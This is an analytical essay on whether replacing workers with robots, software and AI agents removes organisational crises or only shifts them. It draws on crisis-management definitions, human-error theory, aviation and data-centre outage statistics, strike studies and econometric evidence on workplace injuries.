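# Replacing workers with robots: whether it removes organisational crises or shifts them

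## Organisational crises, human failures and replacement defined

Replacing a worker with a machine means giving the machine a task that an employee used to do. The machine may be a robot arm in a car plant, a driverless cart in a warehouse, a program that pays invoices or an AI agent that answers customers. The practice is old and still growing. Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026).

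Employers automate to save money, speed up production and fill jobs for which they cannot find people. *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026), an industry publication, promotes the last of these benefits. Employers also automate to avoid human failures. Employees make mistakes, tire, fall ill, quarrel, strike and sometimes steal, and occasionally one of these failures grows into a crisis that threatens the whole organisation. Robots do not tire or take bribes, but they can break down, and people still have to design, maintain and supervise them. Replacing employees may therefore remove these crises or only change their form. Distinguishing between these outcomes requires careful definitions.

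### Crises, accidents and incidents

In *Reframing Crisis Management* (1998, reprinted in Boin's 2008 *Crisis Management*), the management scholars Christine Pearson and Judith Clair proposed an influential definition of an organisational crisis as a low-probability, high-impact event that threatens the organisation's viability. Under this definition, nobody is sure at the time what caused the event, what it will lead to or how to resolve it, and those in charge believe they must decide fast. Their examples include plant explosions, product recalls, bribery, sexual harassment and hostile takeovers.

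Later writers loosened this definition. Bundy, Pfarrer and colleagues (2017), in *Crises and Crisis Management*, reviewed research from 1998 to 2015 and defined a crisis as an event that managers and stakeholders perceive as highly salient, unexpected and potentially disruptive. An event can meet this definition without threatening an organisation's survival. The 1998 definition is more useful for judging the effects of automation because it depends on the size of the loss, which an outsider can at least try to estimate, rather than on how surprised people were.

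Most things that go wrong at work are not crises. The British standard BS 11200, as EPC Resilience's *How Do Incidents and Crises Differ?* quotes it, defines an incident as an adverse event that might cause disruption or loss but falls short of the organisation's own criteria for a crisis. An accident involves harm: *To Err Is Human*, a report on medical safety from the National Academies Press, describes accidents as places where a system failed and the breakdown hurt someone. A train derailment can be any of the three. If a wagon leaves the rails in an empty yard, the railway has an incident, and if the wagon crushes a worker's foot, an accident. James and Wooten, in *How to Display Competence in Times of Crisis*, regard many derailments as an ordinary risk of running trains, and speak of a crisis once one kills people or leaks something toxic in a heavily populated area. (A bribery scandal,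 on the other hand, can ruin a firm without any accident at all.)

James and Wooten also separate sudden crises from smouldering ones. A sudden crisis is an unexpected event over which the organisation has virtually no control and for which few people blame it. Their example is the effect of the attacks of 11 September 2001 on businesses. A smouldering crisis starts as a problem inside the organisation that managers could have seen but did not deal with. At Texaco in the 1990s, for example, Black employees sued over pay and promotion, and recordings of executives using racial slurs then became public. Managers could have found the gaps in pay and promotion before the recordings came out. AACSB's *Crisis Leadership* (2022), an interview with Wooten, contrasts leaders' swift response to urgent crises with their frequent failure to act on smouldering ones.

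The proportion of crises that smoulder first is hard to estimate. The Institute for Crisis Management (2026), an American consulting firm, counted 1.23 million crisis news items for 2025 and classed 65% of them as smouldering, a type it calls predictable and preventable. That share varies considerably from year to year. In 2023 the firm found a nearly even split, and the Institute for Crisis Management (2022) reported that sudden crises led in 2021 for the second year running. The firm also counts news items rather than crises. Sexual harassment rose from 2% of items to 15% in a single year, which the firm attributes largely to more people using the #metoo tag. The 65% figure is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many crises an employer could prevent, through automation or otherwise.

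### Error, incapacity, conflict and misconduct

A human-factor failure arises from what people do, or cannot do, at work. For example, a forklift driver who works nights in a parcel warehouse may misjudge the height of a shelf and drop a pallet, which is an error. The driver may be too tired to steer safely, or at home with flu, which is incapacity. The driver may also join a strike or be harassed by a supervisor, which are conflicts, or steal a few parcels, which is misconduct.

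The types of error listed in *Human error* (2000), by the psychologist James Reason, include slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. In a slip, the plan is right but the person carries it out wrongly; in a lapse, the person forgets a step; in a mistake, the person correctly carries out a wrong plan. Violations, or departures from procedure, are hard to classify as either error or misconduct. The operators at Chernobyl broke plant rules and switched off one safety system after another, but they did so to complete a test, not to enrich themselves. Intent is a workable way to distinguish the two, if misconduct means knowingly breaking a rule to benefit oneself and harm someone else. Misconduct probably accounts for few cases. Reason cites a study of aviation maintenance, which is manual work governed by procedures, that judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless.

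The classes also overlap. Fatigue and understaffing usually come to light as errors, so an accident register will list a dropped pallet when the underlying problem was a driver on a sixth consecutive night shift. Harassment breaks rules, as misconduct does, but it is classed as conflict because it requires two people who deal with each other at work, and replacing one of them ends the contact. These overlaps matter when an employer wants to know which failures a machine has removed. A robot forklift bought to cover absences may well also reduce errors, and the records will not show which of the two problems it solved.

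### Active and latent failures

Failures can be sorted by when they occurred and who was involved, as well as by what went wrong. Safety researchers now use the distinction between active and latent failures that Reason (1990) drew in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*. An active failure is an error or violation with an immediate bad effect, generally committed by someone on the front line, such as a pilot, a train driver or a control-room operator. A latent failure is a decision or action whose damage lies dormant, sometimes for years, until it combines with a local trigger. Designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance staff are most likely to create one.

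A nurse who enters the wrong rate on an infusion pump commits an active failure. AHRQ's *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)* explains that a hospital's decision to buy several types of pump, each with its own controls, is a latent failure because it makes the wrong entry more likely. The loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge also involved both kinds of failure. The crew left harbour with the bow doors open, which was the active failure. The latent failures were overwork, too few crew and management pressure to keep a tight schedule.

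James Reason pictures an organisation's defences (alarms, procedures, watchful staff) as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm gets through only when holes in many slices line up for a moment. Active failures open holes briefly, while latent failures leave them open for a long time or produce the time pressure and fatigue under which people make mistakes.

Reason's evidence that latent failures dominate comes from nuclear power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It attributed 52% to human performance, 33% to design and 7% to manufacturing, so people caused at least 92%, but operators initiated only about 8%. Within the human-performance group, deficient procedures or documentation accounted for 43% of the problems and failure to follow procedures for 16%.

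These figures are forty years old and come from one of the most heavily defended industries, where a single slip by an operator almost never causes harm. A warehouse has far fewer defences between a forklift driver's slip and an injury, so active failures presumably make up a larger share of what goes wrong there. The distinction between active and latent failures still matters for replacement in every industry. Replacing the driver with a robot removes the driver's active failures, but the people who plan the shifts, lay out the aisles and service the vehicles can still create latent ones. The people who write and update the robot's software can now create them too.

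### Robots, software and AI agents

In everyday speech, "robot" covers almost any machine that does a person's work. The robotics vocabulary of the international standards body ISO (2021) defines a robot more narrowly, as a programmed mechanism that moves itself or other things with some degree of autonomy. Autonomy here means the ability to perform intended tasks based on the robot's own state and sensor readings, without human intervention. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable arm with at least three axes, such as one that welds car bodies. It may stand on the floor or be mounted on a mobile platform.

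Mobile robots move around the workplace. A driverless cart that carries pallets between a loading bay and the shelves, for example, shares the floor with people, unlike a welding arm behind a fence. Transport and logistics is now the largest use of professional service robots, which do useful tasks at work outside industrial production. The International Federation of Robotics counted almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, of which 117,000 were for transport and logistics.

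The textbook chapter *Automation* defines automation as any device or system that carries out, wholly or partly, a function that a human operator did or could conceivably do. This includes software automation, which has no physical body. An ordinary example is a script that refunds every order meeting three written conditions. An AI agent is also software, but nobody has written out its steps in advance. It is given a goal, such as settling a customer's complaint, and uses a trained model to choose steps such as reading the message, looking up the order, issuing or refusing a refund, and writing the reply. If the script refunds the wrong people, a programmer can find and correct the faulty condition, but an agent that makes the same error may have no such line of code to correct.

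All of these machines need people to run them. ISO's vocabulary defines an operator, who starts, monitors and stops the robot, and a task programmer, who prepares its program. Both can make mistakes, fall ill, strike or cheat, as could the employee who used to do the robot's task.

### Full and partial replacement

Robots replace workers task by task, and jobs contain many tasks. A night forklift driver in a warehouse moves pallets, but also notices a bent shelf support, mops up a leak and shows a new colleague where the fire exit is. A robot forklift fully replaces the driver in moving pallets if nobody has to steer it, approve its trips or watch it, and only partly if someone in an office still has to approve each trip. Either way, it won't detect the bent shelf support unless someone designed it to. The substitution myth is the assumption that a machine can take over a task and leave the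 rest of the work unchanged.

The usual reference for degrees of partial replacement is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. It describes ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts without asking. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports on request at level 8 and reports when its own program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

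The model applies the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A single machine can therefore sit at several levels at once. The robot forklift may read every pallet label and rank the next ten trips without help, which is a high level for gathering and analysing. If it then waits for a dispatcher to approve a trip, its level for choosing is 5. Full replacement in a task means a high level on all four functions. When replacement is partial, the person and the machine may be complementary, so that better work by one makes the other's work more valuable, or they may get in each other's way.

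The scale describes how a designer has divided the work, but it is less clear whether it predicts what people then do. Jamieson and Skraaning, writing on human factors, accept that models of this kind, which rest on a theory of how individuals process information, may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. For example, a dispatcher who must approve every trip is at level 5 on the scale, but by the three-hundredth trip of the night may be pressing the button without looking.

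### Four results of replacement, and how to add them up

Once a machine has taken over a task, four things can happen to a failure that the employee used to cause.

- It is removed. Nobody calls in sick to drive the forklift, because nobody drives it.
- It becomes rarer. The robot drops a pallet now and then, but less often than the driver did.
- It moves to other people. The driver no longer risks a crushed foot, and the technician who frees jammed robots does.
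- It changes in kind or severity. Instead of one driver missing one night, a software fault stops every vehicle on the site.

Replacement removes a failure if the failure disappears or becomes rarer and nothing else gets worse to offset the gain. It shifts the failure if the gain is partly or wholly offset because other failures arise, different people bear the losses, or failures become more severe. A shift can still be an improvement overall, because the new losses may be smaller than the old ones.

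To find out, one has to add up losses, not events. Let $f_i$ be the number of times a year that failure type $i$ occurs, and $s_i$ the average loss each time. The expected yearly loss is then

$$L = \sum_i f_i \, s_i$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the warehouse has the following failures before and after it buys robot forklifts.

| Failure | Before (euros a year) | After (euros a year) |
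|---|---|---|
| Dropped pallet | 40 × 500 = 20,000 | 4 × 500 = 2,000 |
| Night without a driver | 10 × 2,000 = 20,000 | 0 |
| Software fault that stops the site | 0 | 0.5 × 100,000 = 50,000 |
| Total | 50 events, 40,000 | 4.5 events, 52,000 |

The number of events falls by 91%, but the expected loss rises by 30%. If a stoppage cost 60,000 euros instead of 100,000, the number of events would fall by the same amount, while the expected loss would fall by a fifth from its original level, to 32,000 euros. The break-even point is 76,000 euros per stoppage, and counting incidents does not show whether the warehouse is above or below it.

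Counts mislead in other ways too. A fault that occurs at random, once every two years on average, has about a 61% chance ($e^{-0.5}$) of not occurring in the first year and a 22% chance of not occurring in the first three. A manager who reports after twelve months will therefore most likely report a success. The count also depends on whose losses it includes. If the technician works for a contractor, the crushed foot does not appear in the warehouse's own accident register.

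The "before" column also has a flaw, because it omits the failures the driver prevented. Reason, borrowing a phrase, calls reliability a "dynamic non-event" because people keep a system safe by constantly making small adjustments, and when these succeed, nothing happens that anyone would record. If the driver used to spot bent shelf supports, collapsed shelving may appear as a new failure after the change, even though the hazard already existed.

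A correct total does not show whether the warehouse is further from a crisis. With the cheaper stoppage, at 60,000 euros, the expected loss falls by a fifth. Before the robots came, the worst single event in the table cost 2,000 euros, which any going concern can absorb. Now one event costs thirty times as much, and a small firm with thin reserves might not survive it. By Pearson and Clair's test, which is based on rare events that threaten viability, such a firm has lowered its average loss but acquired a possible crisis that it did not have before.

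## The argument that robots remove crises, premise by premise

Employers who automate to avoid crises seldom set out their reasoning in full. A fair reconstruction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most organisational crises come from employees' failures.
2. Machines do not have those failures.
3. Replacing employees with machines takes the people out.
4. Therefore most organisational crises go.

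The conclusion can fail even if every premise is mostly true, because partial truths multiply. Let $p$ be the share of crises that come from employees' failures, $q$ the share of those that involve failures machines do not have, and $r$ the share of these, in turn, that arise in work the machines really take over. Let $n$ be the number of new crises that the machines bring, as a fraction of the old total. For every crisis before replacement, the organisation afterwards has

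$$1 - pqr + n$$

With invented values of 0.7 for $p$, 0.8 for $q$ and 0.6 for $r$, the product $pqr$ is about 0.34. Replacement then removes about a third of the old crises, and the net gain is smaller if $n$ is above zero. The four steps leave out $n$, so anyone who accepts the conclusion also assumes that the machines' own failures cause few crises.

### Do most crises come from employees?

Nobody keeps a reliable register of organisational crises by cause. The nearest substitute is the Institute for Crisis Management's tally of crisis news, in which the five largest categories made up 76% of items in 2025. The table also lists, for each kind of crisis, the people without whom it could not happen.

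| Category | Share of items, 2025 | Who has to be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 25.44% | An attacker, usually an outsider |
| Mismanagement | 19.03% | Managers |
| Sexual harassment | 15.26% | Two people who meet through work |
| Discrimination | 8.59% | Someone who decides, and someone whom the decision harms |
| Labour disputes | 7.46% | Employees |

Only labour disputes strictly require a workforce. Harassment and discrimination can occur among a few executives, or between a firm and its customers, but most cases presumably involve employees. Together the three categories come to 31%. Cybercrime and mismanagement come to 44%, and a firm with only owners, managers and machines could suffer both.

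A supporter of the premise could reply that attackers often get in through employees. In the 2025 ransomware attack on the car maker Jaguar, they used stolen employee credentials. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), a review of computing failures for the data-centre certifier Uptime Institute, reports that the attack stopped production for five weeks and cost an estimated £1.9 billion. If all cybercrime counted as an employee failure, the workforce's share would rise to 57%. Counting it this way favours the premise, since robots and AI agents also log in to company systems with credentials that attackers can steal.

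These are shares of news items, not of crises, and one event can produce thousands of items. If the number of harassment items had stayed at its 2024 level, before the surge in #metoo tags, the three workforce categories would have made up about 21% of the 2025 total instead of 31%. Cybercrime's share also nearly doubled, from about 13%. For 2023, the Institute for Crisis Management (2024) ranked catastrophes first, at 26%, and casualty accidents last of its 16 categories, at 0.28%. Replacing a tired driver should help most with accidents, but journalists ignore most workplace accidents, so the 0.28% does not show how common they are. The tally cannot establish $p$, and at most it gives a reason not to assume that employees cause most crises.

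Accident statistics seem to support the premise much better. The best-known figure comes from a US survey of 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the road-safety regulator, summarised in 2015. Investigators assigned the "critical reason" for the crash to the driver in 94% of cases. Officials and companies that promoted driverless cars turned this into the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes.

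The regulator had defined the critical reason as the last event in the chain leading to a crash, and had warned against reading it as the cause or as a finding of fault. Investigators could assign only one per crash. If a driver brakes too late on an unlit bend with worn tyres, they attribute the crash to the driver and don't count the lighting or the tyres. In 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the federal accident investigation board, called on the government to stop using the figure.

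Its defenders are right that a car that brakes in time avoids a crash, even if late braking would have been only part of the cause. How much a machine would help depends on what the driver got wrong. In 2020 researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, sorted crashes from the same survey by type of error. They estimated that about a third resulted only from failures of perception or from incapacity, such as drowsiness. A machine with good sensors avoids these almost automatically. Many of the others involved choices such as driving too fast, and a driverless car avoids those crashes only if its designers make it put safety ahead of a passenger's wish to arrive sooner.

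The recorded cause of an outage can also hide human error. Donnellan and colleagues generally treat human error as a contributing factor, not the root cause, because the two are so hard to separate. A bad system update may reflect a software defect, an operator's wrong change or a failed test. When a backup generator does not start because a technician serviced it badly, operators usually record a power failure. Of 98 operators who had suffered an outage with a real impact, 87% told the Uptime Institute that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented the latest one. Whether an investigator attributes most outages to employees or managers therefore depends on how far back they trace the causes. If a maintenance schedule led to the technician's mistake, an employer can replace the technician with a robot and still leave that schedule in place.

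### Do machines lack these failures?

The second premise has much better evidence, at least for some failures. Illness is the clearest case, since robots don't get ill. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites Gunadi and Ryu (2021), who found that where robots were more common, fewer people had a work disability or quit for health reasons. It also cites other evidence of fewer injuries. Some of that improvement may come from sparing people heavy work, and some from workers in poor health losing their jobs to robots before they could quit.

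Economists studied worker absence on a large scale during the Covid-19 pandemic and linked heavier use of robots in an industry to a lower risk of contagion, which would make sense if robots put more space between workers. Among listed Chinese manufacturers between 2013 and 2022, those that adopted robots had more resilient supply chains, and so did their suppliers and customers. India's national lockdown in March 2020 was an unusually clean test of firms' preparedness. The government announced it only four hours before it took effect, when the country had fewer than 500 active cases, so firms had no time to buy machines in response. Researchers attributed resilience there to what the firms already had in place, including their exposure to AI.

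None of this evidence isolates the effect of a robot covering for an absent worker. Supply-chain resilience also depends on stocks, spare suppliers and demand. Firms that buy robots tend to be larger and richer, and they often buy other technology. Economists have studied the pandemic using Italian data from 2016 and 2017 on firms' digital tools, but these data cover cloud computing and e-commerce as well as robots. A firm that sells online can keep trading when half its staff are at home. Robots plausibly help with absence, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

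Strikes are a harder case, because a robot cannot strike and some employers seem to buy robots for that reason. The economic theory concerns "holdup", where workers gain bargaining power after their employer has invested in specialised equipment. For example, once a car maker has bought expensive presses that stamp one model's body panels and have little other use, its workers can demand higher wages, because a walkout would leave the presses idle. Robots that do the workers' tasks weaken that threat. *Unions and robots* describes the same mechanism, in which strikes cost an employer less once machines do the manual work.

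In *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, Presidente (2020) tested the theory on 53 countries. He compared labour institutions in 1994, such as union membership and constitutional protection of labour rights, with the growth in robots per thousand workers from 1995 to 2013. Differences in these institutions explained between 10% and 34% of the variation in robot adoption, depending on the specification. The link was more than 20% stronger in industries with large sunk costs, as the theory predicts. A second analysis, by country and industry, showed that robots spread faster where strikes had been frequent before 1995. Workplace data from 28 European countries support the theory less well. Workplaces with employee representatives do use more robots, but past strikes do not seem to explain why. All this evidence concerns why employers automate, and they may be mistaken about what robots will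 do for them.

Evidence from China suggests that conflict can increase. Giuntella and Wang (2019), in *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?*, studied about 8,000 strikes and protests between 2011 and 2016, which the Hong Kong group China Labour Bulletin had collected mainly from social media. They measured each province's exposure to robots as

$$E_{ct} = \sum_s \ell_{cs} \, \frac{R_{st}}{L_s}$$

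where $\ell_{cs}$ is the share of province $c$'s workers who were in industry $s$ in 2000, $R_{st}$ is the number of robots in that industry nationwide in year $t$, and $L_s$ is the industry's workforce in 2000, in thousands. A province with many car workers in 2000 thus scores high once Chinese car makers install many robots, whatever its own factories do. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in strikes and protests, and of 0.6 in those over layoffs.

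Giuntella and Wang call their strike measure noisy. Recorded incidents rose from 184 in 2011 to 2,664 in 2016, and some of that increase may reflect better monitoring. Foreign firms were also moving production out of China at the time, which eliminates jobs and provokes protests too. But the layoff result has a plausible cause. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024) later studied Chinese households in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* and found that the same increase in exposure cut employment by 7% and hourly earnings by 8%. In *Do robots sharpen labour lawsuits in developing countries?*, Tang, Xiao and Luo (2024) found more labour lawsuits in Chinese cities with larger increases in robots between 2007 and 2019, and attributed them to dismissals and cuts in pay and insurance.

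The conflict need not occur at the firm that bought the robots. In French manufacturing between 2010 and 2015, a rise of 20 percentage points in robot use cut employment across an industry by 3.2%, yet hours worked in the firms that adopted robots rose by 10.9%, according to Robohub's report on research by the economist Daron Acemoglu. The adopters took business from competitors. A firm that automates early may therefore see fewer strikes while a slower rival faces anger from the workers it makes redundant. The Chinese figures cover whole provinces and cities, so they do not separate adopters from their rivals.

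A 2026 dispute at the South Korean car maker Hyundai involved workers whom robots had not yet replaced. Union members voted by 92% to authorise a strike and demanded a veto over robots in their factories (Stan, 2026, *Hyundai robot strike*). Hyundai answered that the dispute was about pay and conditions, and that its first Atlas humanoid robots would start work only in 2028, at a plant in the United States (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*). The two sides reached a tentative deal on 25 August, after 60 hours of strikes. By then Hyundai had lost about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Hyundai's own estimate was lower, at more than 1 trillion won (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new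 vehicle production*).

Pay was clearly a large part of the dispute, so the dispute is weak evidence that robots cause strikes, but better evidence that partial automation does not prevent them. South Korea's motor industry already had roughly 100 robots per thousand employees in Presidente's data, compared with 40 in the Netherlands and 5 in Ireland. Its car plants still need people at enough points on the line for a walkout to stop production, and Hyundai lost about 460 vehicles of output for each hour of disruption.

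Aviation offers the strongest evidence that machines can remove human failures. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) divides airliners into four generations by cockpit technology and gives a ten-year average accident rate for each.

| Generation, with first year in service | Cockpit technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | End of series |
|---|---|---|---|
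| 1 (1952) | Dials, early autopilot | 2.45 | about 1981 |
| 2 (1964) | Better autopilot, automatic throttle | 1.11 | about 2008 |
| 3 (1980) | Electronic displays, flight computer, terrain warning | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 (1988) | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 0.04 | 2025 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. Envelope protection means the computer limits commands that would take the aircraft outside safe flight, such as a command to raise the nose so far that the wings lose lift.

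The technology accounts for only part of the fall from 2.45 to 0.04. The first two series end long before the other two, and in the meantime airlines trained crews to communicate better, regulators tightened their rules, and safety management improved. Airbus credits all of these as well as the technology. Comparing generations 3 and 4 over the same ten years removes most of the effect of these other changes. The newer aircraft still have a rate more than three times lower, although richer and better-run airlines may be more likely to fly them.

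The breakdown by accident type is more convincing evidence than the totals. Generation 3 introduced terrain warning and better navigation displays, and its crews flew sound aircraft into the ground 87% less often than those of generation 2. Generation 4 introduced envelope protection, and fatal loss of control in flight was 91% less common than in generation 3. Better training in general would not obviously explain why the largest falls were in the accidents each device was meant to prevent.

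Airbus has an interest in these figures, since its own aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. A Boeing 787, also a generation 4 aircraft, crashed that year and killed 260 people, but Airbus leaves the crash out because investigators have not yet established the cause. Generation 4 aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025 and presumably fewer in each earlier year, so one more fatal accident would add at least 0.005 to their rate of 0.04, which would not change the ranking. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 2025 and Airbus counted three, but IATA's count covers more flights.

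Automation has replaced only part of the airliner crew. Generation 4 aircraft still have two pilots, who can take over when the automation fails. Early Boeing 747s and the DC-10 also carried a flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems. On their successors, the 747-400 and the MD-11, computers and the two pilots do that work. Fatal accidents continued to fall, so removing this job at least did not prevent the improvement. This supports the second premise, but only for one well-defined job in an industry that spends heavily on testing its machines.

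Machines also fail in their own ways. Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026) warns that "more automation can cause different classes of problems". In its latest survey, 53% of respondents named software or firmware faults as a common cause of major system outages, and 51% named configuration and change management. Donnellan and colleagues take this as a sign that risk is moving from operators' errors to software. With only 74 respondents, however, the gap amounts to about one person. Software faults clearly matter, but it will take several more surveys to establish whether they are overtaking operators' errors.

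### Does replacement take the people out?

The third premise is true by definition within a single task, but that is not enough to support the conclusion, because crises arise from the work of the whole organisation.

The psychologist Nadine Sarter, with David Woods and Charles Billings, applied the idea of the substitution myth to airline cockpits in *Automation Surprises* (1997). Automation required crews to program the computer, keep track of which mode it was in and decide when to intervene, and they could make mistakes in each of these new tasks. Lisanne Bainbridge had made a related point about industrial operators in 1983.

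Sidney Dekker and Woods extended the criticism to a common design method in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). The title refers to lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which engineers used for dividing work between the two. A list might give vigilance to the machine and judgement to the person. Dekker and Woods objected that such lists treat the person's strengths and weaknesses as fixed, when handing a task to a machine creates new ones, often unexpectedly. A forklift driver who knows the aisles well may be poor at judging from an office screen whether a stationary robot has broken down or is waiting for someone to pass.

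A warehouse without drivers still has designers, maintainers and managers, who can create latent failures. It also has supervisors, who may override a safety stop to clear a backlog, and customers, who send wrong addresses and badly packed goods that an experienced driver might have noticed. Some of these people work for other companies, so the warehouse may employ fewer people but depend on as many as before.

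Firms that buy robots often do not shrink. Acemoglu et al. (2025) found that Dutch firms that adopted robots produced about 15% more than similar firms that did not, and employed 4% more people. Expanding firms may be more likely to buy robots, so the robots may not have created the jobs. Still, these figures do not fit the idea that an organisation loses its workers as it adopts robots.

The remaining work may also become more tiring. *Does robotization affect job quality?* (2022) combined robot data with European surveys of working conditions and found that work became more intense in local labour markets where robots spread. The physical environment, skills and discretion at work did not change measurably. Because these results describe local labour markets rather than the staff of particular automated plants, they don't show who bore the extra pressure. If people working beside the robots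 bore it, an employer who automated to avoid fatigue has shifted some of it to them.

Data centres are a good test of the third premise because they run with very few staff. Automatic systems distribute the work among thousands of servers, switch to backup power and reroute traffic when a connection fails. If replacing people also removed their failures, human error should be a minor problem there.

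Donnellan and colleagues asked operators how far human error had contributed to their significant outages over the previous three years, and 92% of the 220 who answered said it had contributed at least a little. Those operators split almost evenly between calling it a minor, a moderate and a major factor. The 92% is a share of operators, not of outages, since an operator with four outages could report human error because of only one. The Uptime Institute has historically estimated that between two-thirds and four-fifths of major outages involve some human error, which is a better guide to the share of outages.

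The most common forms of such error include staff not following procedures, according to 59% of operators. Others named faulty procedures, too few staff and poor design, which are latent failures by managers and designers. Some of the worst cases involved maintenance, which nobody has fully automated. In late 2025 a mistake during work on a cooling system shut down a data centre used by the American exchange operator CME and disrupted trading worldwide for 11 hours. Earlier that year a battery caught fire while it was being removed from a South Korean government facility. The fire disrupted hundreds of systems, including emergency services, and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data.

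These figures cannot show how often data centres would fail if people did all the switching by hand. They would most likely fail far more often, and the switching would be too slow for a bank to rely on. The share of operators reporting an outage with a real impact in the previous three years fell from 74% in 2020 to 50% by 2025. Donnellan and colleagues attribute this fall to better infrastructure, monitoring and working practices, with automatic rerouting as one likely contributor among several.

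The worst outages have not become less common recently. Operators rated 9% of their most damaging outages as serious or severe in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Because fewer operators had any outage, the share of all operators with a serious or severe one barely changed, from about 4.8% in the 2024 survey to 5% in the 2025 survey, a difference of one or two operators in samples of about 750. The recent decline has therefore been in milder outages rather than in those most likely to threaten an organisation.

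## Workplace injuries after robots arrive

Injuries are the best-measured test of whether robots remove losses or shift them. Many injuries result from human failings such as error, fatigue and haste, so their number should fall if machines take over the work in which people fail. American employers record injuries in standard categories, which separate a cut that needs stitches from an injury that keeps someone at home, and the government counts workplace deaths separately. Researchers can therefore check whether a fall in minor injuries comes with a rise in serious ones.

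### How economists isolate the effect of robots

Comparing injury rates at factories with and without robots would mislead. A plant may buy robots because its workers keep getting hurt, which makes robots look dangerous. A well-run plant may buy robots and also train its staff well, which makes robots look safer than they are. Researchers also often do not know which plants have robots, because the International Federation of Robotics counts them by industry and country.

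Economists therefore estimate an area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) built this measure for American local labour markets in *Robots and Jobs*, and Giuntella and Wang's measure for China has the same form. For example, if a tenth of an area's workers make cars, and car makers nationwide have 50 robots per thousand workers while other industries have none, the area's exposure is 5 robots per thousand workers.

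Purchases of robots may still depend on something that affects injuries too. When car sales boom, for instance, American car makers may buy more robots and also run extra shifts, on which tired people get hurt. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, dealt with this problem by using European robots as an instrument, which is a variable that predicts American exposure but should affect American injuries in no other way. For area $c$ in year $t$, the instrument is

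$$Z_{ct} = \sum_s \ell_{cs}^{1970} \, \frac{R_{st}^{EU}}{L_s^{EU}}$$

where $\ell_{cs}^{1970}$ is the share of the area's workers who were in industry $s$ in 1970, before robots were common. The fraction is the number of robots per thousand workers in that industry in Europe, taken at the 30th percentile of nine countries because American adoption followed that level closely. A boom in American car sales should not lead French firms to buy robots, but a cheaper welding robot will sell on both continents.

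The researchers first use the instrument to predict each area's exposure. They then compare injury rates with the predicted exposure, allowing for permanent differences between areas and for changes that affect every area in the same year. This shows whether injuries fell faster in the areas where European trends predict more robots.

This method works only if robot adoption in Europe is linked to American injuries solely through robot adoption in America. If the industries that bought robots on both continents also fitted better machine guards at the same time, the method would wrongly attribute the guards' effect to the robots. Gihleb and colleagues checked whether injury rates were already falling between 1996 and 2001 in the areas that gained the most robots between 2005 and 2011, and found no sign that they were. An older trend is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the check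 cannot rule out the effect of another change made when the robots were introduced.

### Fewer injuries in factories

Gihleb and colleagues applied the method to records that the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, collected from about 80,000 workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011, mostly larger employers in hazardous industries. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure (1.34 robots per thousand workers) lowered injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, or 16% of the average. Without the instrument, the estimated fall is about a third larger.

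The fall came from manufacturing, where injuries dropped by 1.75 per 100 workers, or 28%. Transport, trade and services had few industrial robots and showed no clear effect. This pattern supports the view that robots caused the fall. These are rates per worker, so the fall is not simply the result of factories employing fewer people. It may partly reflect factories having fewer dangerous jobs, which is how robots are meant to reduce injuries.

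Exposure rose by only 0.37 robots per thousand workers over the period, much less than an increase of 1.34. The actual rise implies about 0.33 fewer injuries per 100 workers, or roughly 5% of the average.

The fall also came almost entirely from milder injuries, after which people kept working, usually on lighter duties. Injuries that led to days off, restricted duties or a transfer to another job fell by 0.84 per 100 workers, but those that led to days off, taken alone, showed a small rise well within the margin of error. Some economists distrust the figures on days off because employers may report them badly, so serious injuries could have fallen too.

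In Germany, Gihleb and colleagues followed 6,228 individuals up to 2016. They assigned each person the robot exposure of the industry where they worked in 1994, and tracked how each person's health changed as that industry bought robots. A rise of one standard deviation in exposure went with a 5% lower risk of disability and a 4% lower chance of having a physically demanding job. The fall in disability was small in absolute terms, at 0.3 percentage points from 6.4%. In an earlier draft with the same title, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2020) also estimated 25% fewer accidents at work. However, the German survey stopped including questions about accidents in 1999, so that estimate covers only a few years of robot data.

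### More deaths, but of what kind?

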